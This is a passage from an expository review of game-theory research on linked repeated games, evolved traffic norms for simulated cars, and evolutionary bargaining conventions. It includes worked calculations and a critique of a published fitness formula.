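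Montez and colleagues tested these predictions on 436 students, who played both games with one partner or each game with a different partner. The chance of another round was 10%, 50% or 90%. At 50%, having a single partner should have raised cooperation in the hard game, but it made no significant difference at any of the three levels.

However, the students did link the games. The table shows how those who had cooperated in both games responded to a defection in one, when the chance of another round was 50%.

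| Response | Same partner in both games | Different partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both | 30% | 17% |
| Cooperate in one | 45% | 68% |
| Defect in both | 25% | 15% |

Playing both games with the same partner made people more likely to cooperate in both but also more likely to defect in both, and these effects cancelled out. In a second experiment, 128 students played the hard game first in each round and saw the result before playing the easy one. This let them punish a defection in the hard game immediately, which lowers the threshold for cooperating in both to about 0.06. Overall cooperation still didn't rise.

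In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) added a group that played only one game. Their 316 students played donation games in which a player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the other player received 4 or 3.

| | One game only | Two games, same partner | Two games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-benefit game** | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
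| **Low-benefit game** | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Students who played both games with the same partner again linked them. In the high-benefit game, they cooperated 90.5% of the time after their partner had cooperated in both games, but only 64.8% after the partner had defected in the low-benefit one. When students had a different partner in each game, the figures were 85.8% and 84.2%.

People cooperated less when they played two games, whether or not they had the same partner in both, so linkage is unlikely to be the main cause. They also cooperated less in the first round, before there was any defection to punish. Playing two games at once seems to have made people more cautious, perhaps because two games are harder to think about than one.

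Rossetti and colleagues had used simulations like those of Donahue and colleagues to predict more cooperation with a single partner. They then added human limitations to the model. Cooperation with a single partner fell when agents revised their strategy in one game without considering its effect on the other. It rose when agents sometimes confused which game a defection had occurred in, since this gave them more reason to respond the same way to a defection in either game. The experiment can't show which limitations affected the students. Software agents may not share them, so the results weaken Donahue and colleagues' prediction for people more than for programs.

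### When partners differ between games

Linking games works only between agents that meet in more than one game. Basak and Sengupta gave 100 simulated agents a separate network for each game and let them link games only with neighbours they had in both. When agents had 20 neighbours in each game, cooperation between shared neighbours increased steadily as the number of shared neighbours rose, but average cooperation with all neighbours first fell and then rose.

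Cooperation exceeded its starting level only when the overlap between the networks was about 0.7 or more. Overlap means the number of connections that appear in both networks divided by the number that appear in at least one. To reach 0.7, an agent with 20 neighbours in each game would need about 16 or 17 of them to be the same in both. At intermediate levels of overlap, agents evolved strategies that were less likely to return cooperation, even towards neighbours they met in only one game.

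Real networks may overlap much less than this. Basak and Sengupta examined marriage and business ties among Renaissance families in Florence, and lunches and research collaborations in a Danish computer science department. The overlap in each pair was between 0.30 and 0.34. Linkage also matters less when agents have few partners. Agents with the same four neighbours in both games cooperated 94.8% of the time in the high-benefit game and 80.6% in the low-benefit game even without linkage.

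Agents must also recognise each other across games. Donahue and colleagues point out that a company can't link its markets if independent divisions run them. An owner that runs a separate program in each market, with no shared memory, would have the same problem. A program that uses a different name in each game could avoid punishment in one for what it did in another.

Linking games can be worse than keeping them separate if agents blame the wrong partner. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) simulated agents that sometimes responded to their current partner as if it were their previous one. In a population using tit for tat, a single agent that always defected eventually turned everyone else into defectors, however rare the confusion. Agents that forgave a third of defections could contain the damage. In groups of 16,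 they still earned more than the defector when confusion affected up to 85% of meetings if the agents were arranged in a ring, or up to 41% if everyone met everyone.

### How errors spread

Even when agents recognise each other perfectly, linking games can let a mistake in one end cooperation in all of them. If two agents play grim trigger in a single game and each makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, they have a 13% chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. If they link two such games, the chance falls to about 2%.

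More forgiving agents suffer less, but they don't avoid the problem. Basak and Sengupta made agents misremember their partners' moves in the high-benefit game while remembering the low-benefit game perfectly. As these errors increased, cooperation in the low-benefit game fell from 83% to 61% with linkage but stayed at about 85% without it. Linkage slowed the decline in the high-benefit game, although cooperation there eventually collapsed with or without it. Agents that often misjudge one game should be cautious about using it to decide how to act in another.

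### When linkage protects bad conduct

The same threats can enforce conduct that harms outsiders. For firms that compete in several markets, "cooperation" can mean keeping prices high, and a firm that cuts its price in one market may face retaliation in all of them. Pricing algorithms raise the same concern. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, a study of airlines, found that carriers sharing few markets did not cooperate on fares, while those sharing many coordinated almost perfectly. Sharing more markets made a difference only when carriers had low or moderate contact. Such evidence is hard to interpret because firms choose their markets, and those that choose the same ones may be alike in other ways that affect prices.

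Good and bad cooperation can also depend on each other. *Interactions across multiple games* (Bendor, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of police officers who back each other up in danger but also conceal each other's misconduct. An officer who reports a partner may get no help in the next emergency.

In one of their numerical examples, the discount factor is 0.6, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each officer, and an officer gains 1 by withholding help. If a team handles only emergencies, which arise in half of all rounds, future cooperation is worth

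$$\frac{0.6}{1-0.6} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.75.$$

This is less than 1, so the officers don't help each other. Suppose the team instead spends two thirds of its time on traffic duty, where a chance to collude over bribes arises in three quarters of rounds. Future cooperation is then worth exactly 1, just enough to make them help. The prospect of colluding over bribes sustains the help, so removing the opportunities for bribes would end both.

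Bendor and colleagues also show when breaking up teams can end the concealment of misconduct without ending mutual help. Suppose that officers gain 1 by withholding help but 2 by reporting misconduct, that emergencies arise in half of rounds, and that chances for misconduct arise in a quarter. Mutual cooperation is again worth 1. Officers can sustain mutual help alone if their discount factor is at least 0.67, but they need about 0.73 to sustain concealment as well. With a discount factor of 0.9, they do both. If each team has a 22% chance of being broken up after every round, the effective discount factor falls to 0.7, and officers still help each other but stop concealing misconduct. This assumes that teams settle on the equilibrium that is best for themselves, and that former partners never meet again. Officers must also be more tempted to report misconduct than to withhold help. Otherwise,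 breaking up teams often enough to end concealment ends mutual help too.

Changing the payoffs can also help, but a bonus for mutual help makes the whole relationship more valuable, which strengthens the threat that keeps officers silent. A reward for reporting misconduct is more targeted because it makes defection more tempting only where cooperation is harmful. If the reward deters collusion, the organisation never has to pay it.

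## How can selection build one code from a rule for each game?

Unlike Bednar and Page's two-state agents, a program that can store a separate rule for each game doesn't need to use the same habit in all of them. In a society of such programs, several rules can compete in each game, and the winning rules together form the code. Morales and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it on simulated cars at a road junction. The algorithm receives no advance information about which games the cars will play or what the payoffs are.

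### From a collision to a rule

At each time step, a car either goes forward or stops. The cars start without any rules, so they crash. A central system watches them and repeats six steps:

1. It detects a conflict, which here means a collision. The designers have to specify what counts as one.
2. It goes back one time step and records what each of the cars could see. This description defines a new game, with one role for each car.
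3. It identifies the action that caused the crash, in this case going forward. It then writes one candidate rule for each way of forbidding that action: to neither car, to the car on the left, to the car on the right, or to both.
4. It gives each candidate to an equal share of the cars, so each of the four starts at 25%.
5. Whenever cars play this game again, it records their rewards and estimates what each combination of rules pays.
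6. At the end of each round, it lets the fitter rules spread under the replicator dynamics and hands out rules to the next population in the new proportions.

A car that has met many games holds one rule for each of them.

The system has to estimate payoffs from experience because the same action can turn out differently. A car may stop correctly and still be hit by the car behind it. If cars have played a combination of rules $k$ times and received rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ in a given role, the estimated payoff is

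$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta^{\,k-j}\, r_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta^{\,k-j}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the value in the main experiment, each reward counts 80% as much as the one after it. A reward of 1 followed by a reward of 0 gives an estimate of 0.44, instead of the unweighted average of 0.5.

### The junction example

Suppose two cars approach a junction from different sides. A car gets 0 if it crashes, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it goes forward safely. To keep the example small, Morales and colleagues consider only two rules, "never give way" and "give way to the right", which makes the car on the left stop. The left car's payoff is listed first.

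| | Right car never gives way | Right car gives way to the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left car never gives way** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Left car gives way to the right** | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 1 |

The right car's rule makes no difference, because neither rule tells it to stop.

Suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to cars on the right. Every car is on the left as often as on the right. A car that never gives way always crashes when it is on the left, and gets 0. When it is on the right, it gets 1 if the other car stops, which happens half the time, so its fitness is 0.25. A car that gives way to the right gets 0.7 on the left and an average of 0.5 on the right, so its fitness is 0.6.

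The average fitness in the population is 0.425. Under the replicator dynamics, the share of cars that give way to the right rises to

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.425) = 0.5875.$$

### A mistake in the fitness formula

The example gives sensible numbers, but the general formula behind it contains a mistake. It defines the fitness of a rule $n$ as

$$f(n) = \sum_{i} \; \sum_{\mathbf{n}\,:\,n_i = n} \rho_i(\mathbf{n})\, p(\mathbf{n}),$$

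where $i$ is the car's role, $\mathbf{n}$ is a combination of rules in which that car uses $n$, and $p(\mathbf{n})$ is the product of the shares of all the rules in the combination. This product includes the share of $n$ itself. But a car that already uses $n$ only needs to know how likely it is to meet each of the other rules. The printed formula therefore multiplies each rule's score by the rule's own share, which penalises rare rules for being rare.

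Let $x$ be the share of cars that give way to the right. The printed formula gives $x(1-x)$ for "never give way" and $x(0.7+x)$ for "give way to the right". The standard formula, averaged over the two roles, gives $x/2$ and $(0.7+x)/2$.

| Share giving way to the right | Printed: never give way | Printed: give way to the right | Standard: never give way | Standard: give way to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
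| 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0071 | 0.005 | 0.355 |

The mistake doesn't show in the worked example because multiplying by a share of one half has the same effect as averaging over two roles. But when the better rule has a share of 10%, the printed formula makes it shrink. Under that formula the rule spreads only from a share above 15%, whereas under the standard formula it always spreads. The last row is the most troubling, because nearly all the cars crash whenever they meet, yet the printed formula gives their rule a higher score than the rule that would prevent the crashes.

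The journal version of the study, *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018), repeats the formula, but the published results suggest that the simulator didn't use it. If all four candidate rules start at 25% with the rewards above, the printed formula leads to a society in which every car always gives way. The standard formula leads to one in which cars give way to one side, with small random differences determining which. The simulated societies also settled on one side. (Both calculations ignore cars hit from behind.) Morales and colleagues also describe fitness in the text as an average payoff, which is what the standard formula calculates.

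### Evolutionarily stable normative systems

Morales and colleagues call a set of rules an evolutionarily stable normative system if it contains exactly one evolutionarily stable rule for each game and every agent has adopted it.

Under their formal definition, a rule is stable only if, in every role, it does strictly better than the other candidates or wins a tie-break. This is too strict, because "always give way" and "give way to the right" both require the car on the left to give way, so they tie in that role whatever the other car does. The definition works if it compares average payoffs over both roles. In a society that gives way to the right, a car's average payoff depends on its own rule as follows.

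| The car's own rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 0.85 |
| Always give way | 0.70 |
| Never give way | 0.50 |
| Give way to the left | 0.35 |

Giving way to the right is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is giving way to the left. If a society uses one of these rules, half its cars would have to switch before the other became the better choice. A society that plays twelve such games and settles each separately has 4,096 possible stable codes.

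### What happened in the traffic simulations

The main experiment used two crossing roads on a seven-by-seven grid. Each car could see one cell to its left, one to its right and two ahead. Any difference in what the cars saw counted as a different game. In 1,000 runs, the rules took an average of 54 rounds of 200 time steps to settle. The system found 64 games of four types.

| Situation | Games | Winning rule |
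|---|---|---|
| Two cars cross paths and one should stop | 12 | Give way to the right 49%, to the left 51% |
| Two cars meet where the road is blocked | 7 | Always give way 100% |
| A car follows another that may stop ("prevention" games) | 40 | Stop 90% or 10% (see below) |
| A car is stuck in a traffic jam | 5 | Stop 100% |

The paper gives conflicting results for the prevention games. In the text, the rule to stop and keep a safe distance won 90% of the time and the rule to go won 10%, but the table of results reverses these figures. The text is probably right, because up to 90% of these games ended with the rule to stop in a later experiment in the same paper with the same rewards. Both outcomes make sense for an individual car, because going forward has a higher expected reward than stopping if the risk of a crash is below 30%, and the car in front doesn't always stop. Since the rule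 to go sometimes won, the codes did not prevent every collision, contrary to the paper's summary. In the later experiment, they prevented up to 93% of collisions.

That experiment varied the reward for stopping safely from 0 to 1, to represent different levels of concern about avoiding a crash. When stopping was worth nothing, the rules took 286 rounds to settle, the cars never gave way, and they avoided no collisions. With rewards between 0.1 and 0.3, they avoided up to 80% of collisions. The best results came at 0.7 and 0.8. When stopping was worth as much as going forward, all the cars adopted "always give way", which suited the payoffs and prevented every collision but left them standing at the junction indefinitely.

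Results may be poor at low rewards because the better rules disappear from the population before they can outperform the others. When the four rules start with equal shares of the population and the stopping reward is 0.2, "never give way" starts with a fitness of 0.5 and the two one-sided rules start with 0.35. Stability alone doesn't explain the poor results, because by the standard formula, giving way to one side is stable for any stopping reward between 0 and 1.

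Morales and colleagues also tested whether an established code could withstand newcomers. In each of 100 runs, all the cars began with the same evolved code, and the system kept introducing cars with random alternative rules for 400 rounds. The original code prevailed in every run. In a similar test, detailed in the 2018 version, the system picked 10 of 100 cars each round and replaced about a tenth of each one's rules, so only about one car in a hundred received a new rule for any given game. Overturning a rule about giving way would have taken about fifty cars with a new rule. The test shows that the code survives scattered, uncoordinated changes, but not that it could survive a group of cars arriving with the same rival rule.

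### Do the rules fit together?

The algorithm scores each rule only in its own game and does not separately test whether the whole set makes sense. However, the cars play all their games in the same traffic, so one rule can affect another's score. If a car gives way at the junction and the car behind runs into it, the rule to give way gets a reward of 0.

The 2018 version adds a third action, accelerating, and the system finds 89 games. With cautious drivers, cars learn to give way at the junction and to keep their distance in the queue behind it, and neither rule is much use without the other. Morales and colleagues then make the drivers impatient on the approach road, where accelerating safely is worth 0.7 and stopping only 0.35, but leave them cautious at the junction.

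In every run, the cars in the queue settled on a rule that let them keep going. Stopping at the junction was now dangerous, so the cars there adopted a different kind of rule, which forbade one car from stopping or going at normal speed. That car could only accelerate and cross ahead of the other. It was the car on the left in half the cases and the car on the right in the other half.

If a designer solved the two games separately, the combined rules would cause rear-end collisions. Cars that play only the junction game learn to give way, and cars in a queue that never has to stop learn to keep going.

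A shorter conference version of the study, *Evolutionary Synthesis of Stable Normative Systems* by Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, gives some evidence about whole codes. Its 500 runs ended in twelve different codes. One that gave priority to cars from the right won 67% of the time, and one that favoured cars from the left won 18%. The others differed from these in only one or two rules. No code mixed the two kinds of priority, although most would have if chance had settled each game separately. The paper doesn't explain this consistency, or why right-hand priority won so much more often in these runs than in the later experiments.

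These codes fit together only in a limited sense. The system attributes each collision to what the cars did one step earlier, so it can't detect a rule that causes trouble much later. It also can't recognize that two games are alike. Even a third car in the background makes a new game, so a society has to learn to give way to the right separately in each game where cars cross paths. The cars' rules also ignore what another car did before, so the cars can't link games as Donahue and colleagues' agents do.

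Other models build the connections between rules into the agents' payoffs. In *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, Vouros (2015) considers agents that belong to several teams and have to agree on when to do joint work. An agent can't schedule the tasks of incompatible roles at the same time. Its payoff combines the value it places on its preferred times with a bonus for every constraint it satisfies and a penalty for every one it violates. A rule that suits one team can therefore score badly because it clashes with the agent's duties to another. Agents learn from the choices of their neighbours, and a rule counts as a norm when every pair of agents in the same two roles follows it.

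### What if agents don't obey?

In the 2017 and 2018 journal studies, cars always followed the rules they held. This is less of a limitation in the junction game because the four candidates cover every combination of going and stopping. If none of them beats the established rule, a car can't gain by always breaking it in one role or both. In the conference version, cars broke their rules 10% of the time, which helped the system identify unnecessary rules because it could check whether cars crashed when they broke one.

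Obedience matters more when a rule serves a purpose that the agents don't share. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that selection by individual payoff can't produce a rule against collisions among cars that don't mind colliding, and they propose adding sanctions. A later design, described by the SENSE project, takes the games, the agents' preferences and a set of possible sanctions as inputs. It looks for stable rules, which agents will keep, that also score well on a measure chosen by a policy maker outside the society.

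In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022), agents can break a rule and explain why. Each agent decides whether its owner's phone should ring, and the people nearby can sanction it. A rule might be "if the call is urgent, ring". An agent starts with no rules, generates some at random, learns how well they predict its rewards, and combines the best ones to make new rules. When several rules apply to the same call, such as one about urgent calls and one about meetings, the agent compares the rewards they predict, giving more weight to rules that have been accurate. It can also replace a narrow rule with a more general one that predicts better, which Morales and colleagues' system can't do.

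Some agents also explained an action by listing the rules that supported it. An observer withheld the sanction if the listed rules that it shared outweighed the rules the agent had broken. The table shows the results for agents that gave equal weight to everyone's payoff. Each simulation ran eight times for 10,000 steps.

| Type of agent | Average payoff measure | Actions that others saw as following the norms |
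|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.68 | 27% |
| Evolving rules | 1.21 | 56% |
| Evolving rules with explanations | 1.94 | 89% |

Without explanations, agents settled on three cautious rules: ring for urgent calls, for callers the owner knows, and for any call in an emergency room. With explanations, they settled on the single rule of ringing for every call, which would include a stranger's casual call in a library.

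The payoffs help explain this odd result. A person in a library normally loses 1 when someone else's phone rings, but gains 1 if they accept the explanation. Part of the advantage of explaining therefore comes from the assumption that persuasion turns a nuisance into a benefit. Agrawal and colleagues do show that agents can build and revise explicit rules without a central author, even when the agents sometimes break those rules.

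### Can agents do without the central system?

In Morales and colleagues' algorithm, the cars supply only the experience, and the central system does everything else. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) object that such a system assumes an all-knowing authority and stops working if that authority fails. They also criticise earlier methods for leaving rules fixed once they emerge, even if traffic conditions change.

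In their alternative, called Cha, each car looks for possible conflicts itself. When it finds a new one, it creates a neutral rule that allows it to go. It keeps separate estimates of how well it does by going and by waiting, and the rule gradually becomes an obligation or a prohibition. Cars pass their estimates on to new arrivals with the same goals, so the society keeps its experience when members leave.

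Mashayekhi and colleagues also deal with a problem that evolutionary stability ignores. If traffic is heavy on the road that has priority, a car on the other road may wait indefinitely, although nobody gains by changing the rule. Cha cars therefore have a form of guilt. Let $f_i$ be the total cost that car $i$ has suffered so far, mostly from delay, and $f_j$ the cost to the car that has to wait for it. Each time car $i$ takes its priority, it lowers the value it places on doing so by

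$$\beta_i \max(f_j - f_i - c,\; 0),$$

where $c$ is the inequality it tolerates and $\beta_i$ is how strongly it feels guilt. For example, with costs of 12 and 2, a tolerance of 5 and $\beta_i = 0.5$, the value falls by 2.5 each time. Eventually the car does better by its own reckoning to let the other one through. In simulations, Cha could improve both the total outcome and its fairness. It relies on cars knowing each other's costs and reporting their experience truthfully, and guilt begins only after the rules have settled, because otherwise they might never do so.

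Cha removes the central author, but a designer still specifies what counts as a conflict and sets the payoffs. Other proposals keep more central control. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), special agents write new rules in response to the experiences of ordinary agents, but an "Oracle" must approve each rule before any agent can adopt it. Morales and colleagues themselves outlined a version in which every car would run its own copy of the algorithm and predict which rules would be stable. They did not test this version, which would require each car to observe what the others see and do.

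These methods all rely on trial and error partly because exact solutions are hard to compute. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews methods for generating norms, even finding a single conditional rule that correctly classifies recorded behaviour is NP-complete. Some recent work instead uses a language model to generate the candidates. The prompt in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) contains a management goal and instructions to write one rule with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a means of enforcement and a way to appeal. Such a system could propose rules before any collision has revealed a need for them, but the goal again comes from outside the society.

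## What rules do agents settle on when they bargain?

The simulated cars had little reason to disagree about who should give way, because either one-sided rule served them all equally well. But when a rule divides something between agents in fixed positions, such as buyers and sellers, each side prefers a different rule. They can bargain over the rule implicitly, by making demands and learning which ones succeed, or explicitly, by negotiating an agreement before they play the game.

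### The Nash demand game

The usual model of implicit bargaining is the Nash demand game. Suppose two programs have to divide 100 units of processor time. Each demands an amount without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both programs get what they asked for. Otherwise each gets its disagreement point, which is 0 here.

Every split that uses up all 100 units is an equilibrium. If B demands 30, A does best to demand 70, and if A demands 70, B does best to demand 30. The same reasoning applies to 50/50 and 90/10 splits.

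In 1950 Nash proposed a way to pick one split. If the agents get $x$ and $y$, and their disagreement points are $d_A$ and $d_B$, the Nash solution is the split with the largest product of gains:

$$(x-d_A)(y-d_B).$$

The Nash bargaining solution picks the split that maximizes the product of two agents' gains over what each would get without a deal. If A and B are dividing 100 units and would both get 0 without a deal, the product is largest when each gets 50. If A could get 20 units elsewhere, the product would be $(x-20)(100-x)$, where $x$ is A's share, and it would be largest when A gets 60. A good alternative therefore improves an agent's share even if the agent never uses it.

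### Why precedent leads to the Nash solution

Nash derived his solution from principles that a reasonable agreement should satisfy. Young (1993), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, showed that agents can reach it without knowing those principles. He applied adaptive play to two populations, such as buyers and sellers, where each agent replies to a sample of the other side's past demands. He proved that if errors are rare and the possible demands are finely spaced, the populations spend almost all their time at or near the Nash solution.

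The reason is that the side with the larger share gives in more easily. Suppose sellers get 70 and buyers 30, demands change in steps of 5, and every agent samples 40 past demands. Some buyers then demand 35 by mistake. If they make up a share $p$ of a seller's sample, the seller expects $70(1-p)$ from demanding 70 and a certain 65 from demanding 65. It concedes when

$$65 > 70(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{5}{70},$$

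which takes three mistaken demands out of 40. If sellers demand 75 by mistake, buyers concede only when $p > \tfrac{5}{30}$, which takes seven. Both sides would give up 5 by conceding, but a seller loses 70 if a deal fails and a buyer only 30. The convention therefore moves towards equality more easily than away from it. At 50/50, both sides concede after the same number of mistakes.

Agents with more information get a larger share. Suppose sellers sample 80 past demands and buyers still sample 40. The balanced split now gives sellers two thirds, because at that split it takes about six mistaken demands to make either side concede. A larger sample helps because a few unusual demands make up a smaller part of it. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) describes sample size as bargaining power in its summary of the theorem. A trading platform could therefore tilt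 the convention towards sellers, without setting any prices, by showing them a longer record of past deals than it shows buyers.

Patience has a similar effect. In *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, Robles (2003) added discounting to Young's model and found that an agent's discount factor acts as its bargaining weight in the Nash solution.

### The result depends on how agents err

Naidu, Hwang and Bowles's *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (2010) gives an example in which a different kind of error leads to a different rule. One agent from population A and one from population B each name one of three contracts. If they name the same contract, they get its payoffs, and otherwise both get nothing.

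| Contract (A's payoff, B's payoff) | Product | A's payoff as a share of its best | B's payoff as a share of its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 60 | 300 | 14% | 100% |
| 12, 20 | 240 | 33% | 33% |
| 36, 1 | 36 | 100% | 2% |

The Nash solution is the first contract. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives both sides the same fraction of the best payoff they could get, so it picks the second. (The philosopher David Gauthier built his account of morality as agreement on a closely related idea.)

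If agents err by naming any contract at random, the second contract is stochastically stable. When everyone uses the first contract, A-agents get only 5, so if 12% of B-agents name the third by mistake, A-agents do better to name it too, for a chance at 36. Agents leave the second contract only if 25% of one population makes mistakes. For the third, mistakes by less than 2% are enough, because B-agents get almost nothing from it.

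These mistakes are strange because B-agents with a contract worth 60 would have to ask for one worth 1. Naidu and colleagues think it more realistic that agents deviate on purpose, as employers do when they lock out workers who they think are demanding too much. So they let agents deviate only towards contracts those agents would prefer if everyone adopted them. The deviating agents then have to hold out until the other side accepts a worse contract.

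A share $p$ of A-agents must hold out for 12 to move the society from the first contract to the second. B-agents concede when $20p > 60(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed 75%. To move it back, a share $p$ of B-agents must hold out for 60, and A-agents concede when $5p > 12(1-p)$, or when $p$ exceeds about 71%. The first contract is harder to overturn because $60/20$ is larger than $12/5$, or equivalently, because $5 \times 60$ is larger than $12 \times 20$. The share of holdouts needed therefore depends on Nash's product, even though the agents never multiply their payoffs. The third contract is not stable in the long run, because leaving it for the second takes 75% of B-agents, while getting back takes 95% of A-agents.

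Deliberate deviation also favours smaller groups, because eight agents out of ten are more likely to hold out together than 75 out of 100. In the Nash demand game, by contrast, random and deliberate errors select the same split if the two populations are the same size. An agent that asks for too little still gets a deal, so the other side would risk a sure payoff by raising its own demand.

*A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin* (Hwang and Newton, 2014) added errors that become rarer the more payoff the agent would lose by making them. The table shows which solution is stochastically stable in contract games with large, equal populations.

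| | All errors equally likely | Costly errors rarer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents may err in either direction** | Kalai-Smorodinsky | A new solution |
| **Agents err only by asking for more** | Nash | Egalitarian (equal gains) |

The new solution has an odd property. An agent can end up with less because its best possible payoff has risen.

Programmers choose how their learning agents make errors. Some programs try a random action with a small fixed probability, while others try an action less often the lower its expected payoff. A programmer who chooses between these methods for technical reasons may also be choosing how the agents divide their gains. But the choice of method matters only if the society has time to change its convention. In two populations of 100, about 71 agents would have to hold out at once to overturn even the weakest of the three contracts, so the society would probably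 keep whichever one it adopted first.

### Why equal division often wins

When all the agents belong to one population and cannot tell each other apart, 50/50 is the only efficient split in which everyone makes the same demand. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) simulates agents who meet at random to divide ten dimes, with demands spreading under the replicator dynamics. Of 100,000 random starting populations, 62% ended with everyone demanding five dimes.

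Another 27% ended with two thirds of the agents demanding four and one third demanding six. An agent that demands four always gets it. One that demands six succeeds two thirds of the time, so it also averages four, and a newcomer that demands five averages only 3.3. The mixture is therefore stable even though everyone would do better under equal division. Random errors would eventually end it, but Alexander and Skyrms calculate that 1,334 of the agents demanding six in a population of 10,000 would have to demand five at the same time.

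They then placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each bargained with its eight neighbours and copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after an average of about 16 generations. It failed only when fewer than 17 agents demanded five at the start. Equal division did this well because each agent's neighbours were fixed. When the simulation picked new ones at random in every generation, equal division won only about 68% of the time.

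A group of agents that demand five grows at its edge. Agents just inside the edge have eight neighbours that also demand five, so they earn 40. An agent just outside that demands six gets nothing from its three neighbours that demand five, so it earns at most $5 \times 6 = 30$ from the other five. Agents at the edge therefore copy the demand for five. An agent that demands nine can earn up to 45 and its demand can spread for a while, but its imitators then meet each other and get nothing.

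These results bear on a dispute about Skyrms's earlier work. In 1996 he showed that almost any starting population reaches equal division if agents are somewhat more likely to meet others that make the same demand. With a correlation of 0.2, agents that make up 30% of the population meet their own kind 44% of the time instead of 30%. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that Skyrms had given little reason to expect such a correlation. Agents that demand half gain by meeting each other, but greedy agents, which demand two thirds, get nothing from their own kind, and modest agents, which demand one third, get the same from anyone. When D'Arms and colleagues applied the correlation only to agents that demanded half, some starting populations again ended in a mixture of greedy and modest agents. When greedy agents also avoided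 each other, the set of starting populations that ended in this mixture grew by about 67%.

Alexander and Skyrms reply that their grid doesn't assume correlation. Agents copy their neighbours, so those that make the same demand end up next to each other. *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* responds to D'Arms and colleagues directly, also with a spatial model. The reply works for agents that must deal with whoever is nearby, but less well for programs that can search a large market for partners. A greedy program could look for modest ones, which is the case D'Arms and colleagues had in mind.

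### How meaningless tags lock in unequal shares

Equal division also becomes less secure when agents can tell groups apart. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000), each of 100 agents carries one of two tags unrelated to its abilities. Agents demand 30, 50 or 70 units out of 100. Each remembers the last 20 demands its opponents made, along with their tags. It usually makes the demand that would have done best against agents with its current partner's tag, but occasionally chooses at random.

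Some runs led to equal division throughout. In one run, agents soon shared equally within their own group, but one group demanded 70 from the other and got it. In another, the favoured group shared equally among its own members, while members of the other group also kept failing to agree among themselves. The groups differed only in their tags at the start, so which one gained the advantage was a matter of chance.

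Once such a rule exists, no agent can end it alone. A disadvantaged agent that demands 50 from a partner demanding 70 gets nothing instead of 30. A favoured agent that demands 70 can expect $70(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the share of the disadvantaged agents it remembers that demanded 50. It has a reason to lower its demand to 50 only if $p$ is more than two sevenths. Many disadvantaged agents would therefore have to demand 50 at about the same time to end the rule.

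Axtell and colleagues show that equal division is still stochastically stable, both within and between groups, if memories are long enough and the population is much larger than the memory length. But moves from the class system to equality were too rare for them to study systematically, even with only ten agents in each group and a memory of ten. A proof that equal division prevails in the long run may therefore be of little use in predicting what a society does during its lifetime.

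O'Connor's *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022) reviews many models in which groups reach unequal rules this way. Tags let agents coordinate on different roles, so a 70/30 split wastes no more than a 50/50 split. In the Hawk-Dove game, agents can also avoid fights by using tags, rather than possession, to decide who yields, but with the payoffs used earlier, one group then gets 4 and the other gets 0 every time they meet. Among software agents, a developer's name or a version number could serve as a tag. Hiding such labels would remove the distinction the unequal rule depends on.

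### When agents adapt to their partners

Agents that accommodate others can also undermine equal division. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents that used either obstinate or responsive strategies. An obstinate agent always makes the same demand. A responsive agent recognises its partner's strategy and takes whatever an obstinate partner leaves, but shares equally with another responsive agent.

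If every obstinate agent demands half, everyone gets half, so responsive agents earn as much as the others and can become more common by chance. Once responsive agents make up more than half the population, an obstinate agent that demands everything earns more than half on average. Greedy demands then spread until greedy agents meet each other too often. In the simulations, the equal split was very stable without the responsive strategy, but with it the split repeatedly gave way to periods of unequal demands and failed deals. This resembles the slow loss of vengefulness in Axelrod's metanorms game, where the norm's success also removed the pressure that had kept it in place.

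Agents that dislike unequal outcomes can do better than purely selfish ones. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, models agents that value an outcome at

$$u_i = \pi_i - \alpha\,|\pi_i - \pi_j|,$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two agents' shares and $\alpha$ measures the dislike of inequality. Each pair bargains repeatedly and learns from the other's demands. The agents' dislike of inequality guides their choices, but only the resources they obtain determine which type spreads. Under a broad range of assumptions, the agents that disliked inequality took over the population.

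Agents that dislike inequality are reluctant to accept a small share, which probably helps. In one of Torsell's examples, agents can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. If a selfish agent expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5, it settles for 2.5 once it thinks the chance of 7.5 is above 50%. An agent that dislikes inequality does so only when that chance is above about 71%.

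### Package deals across games

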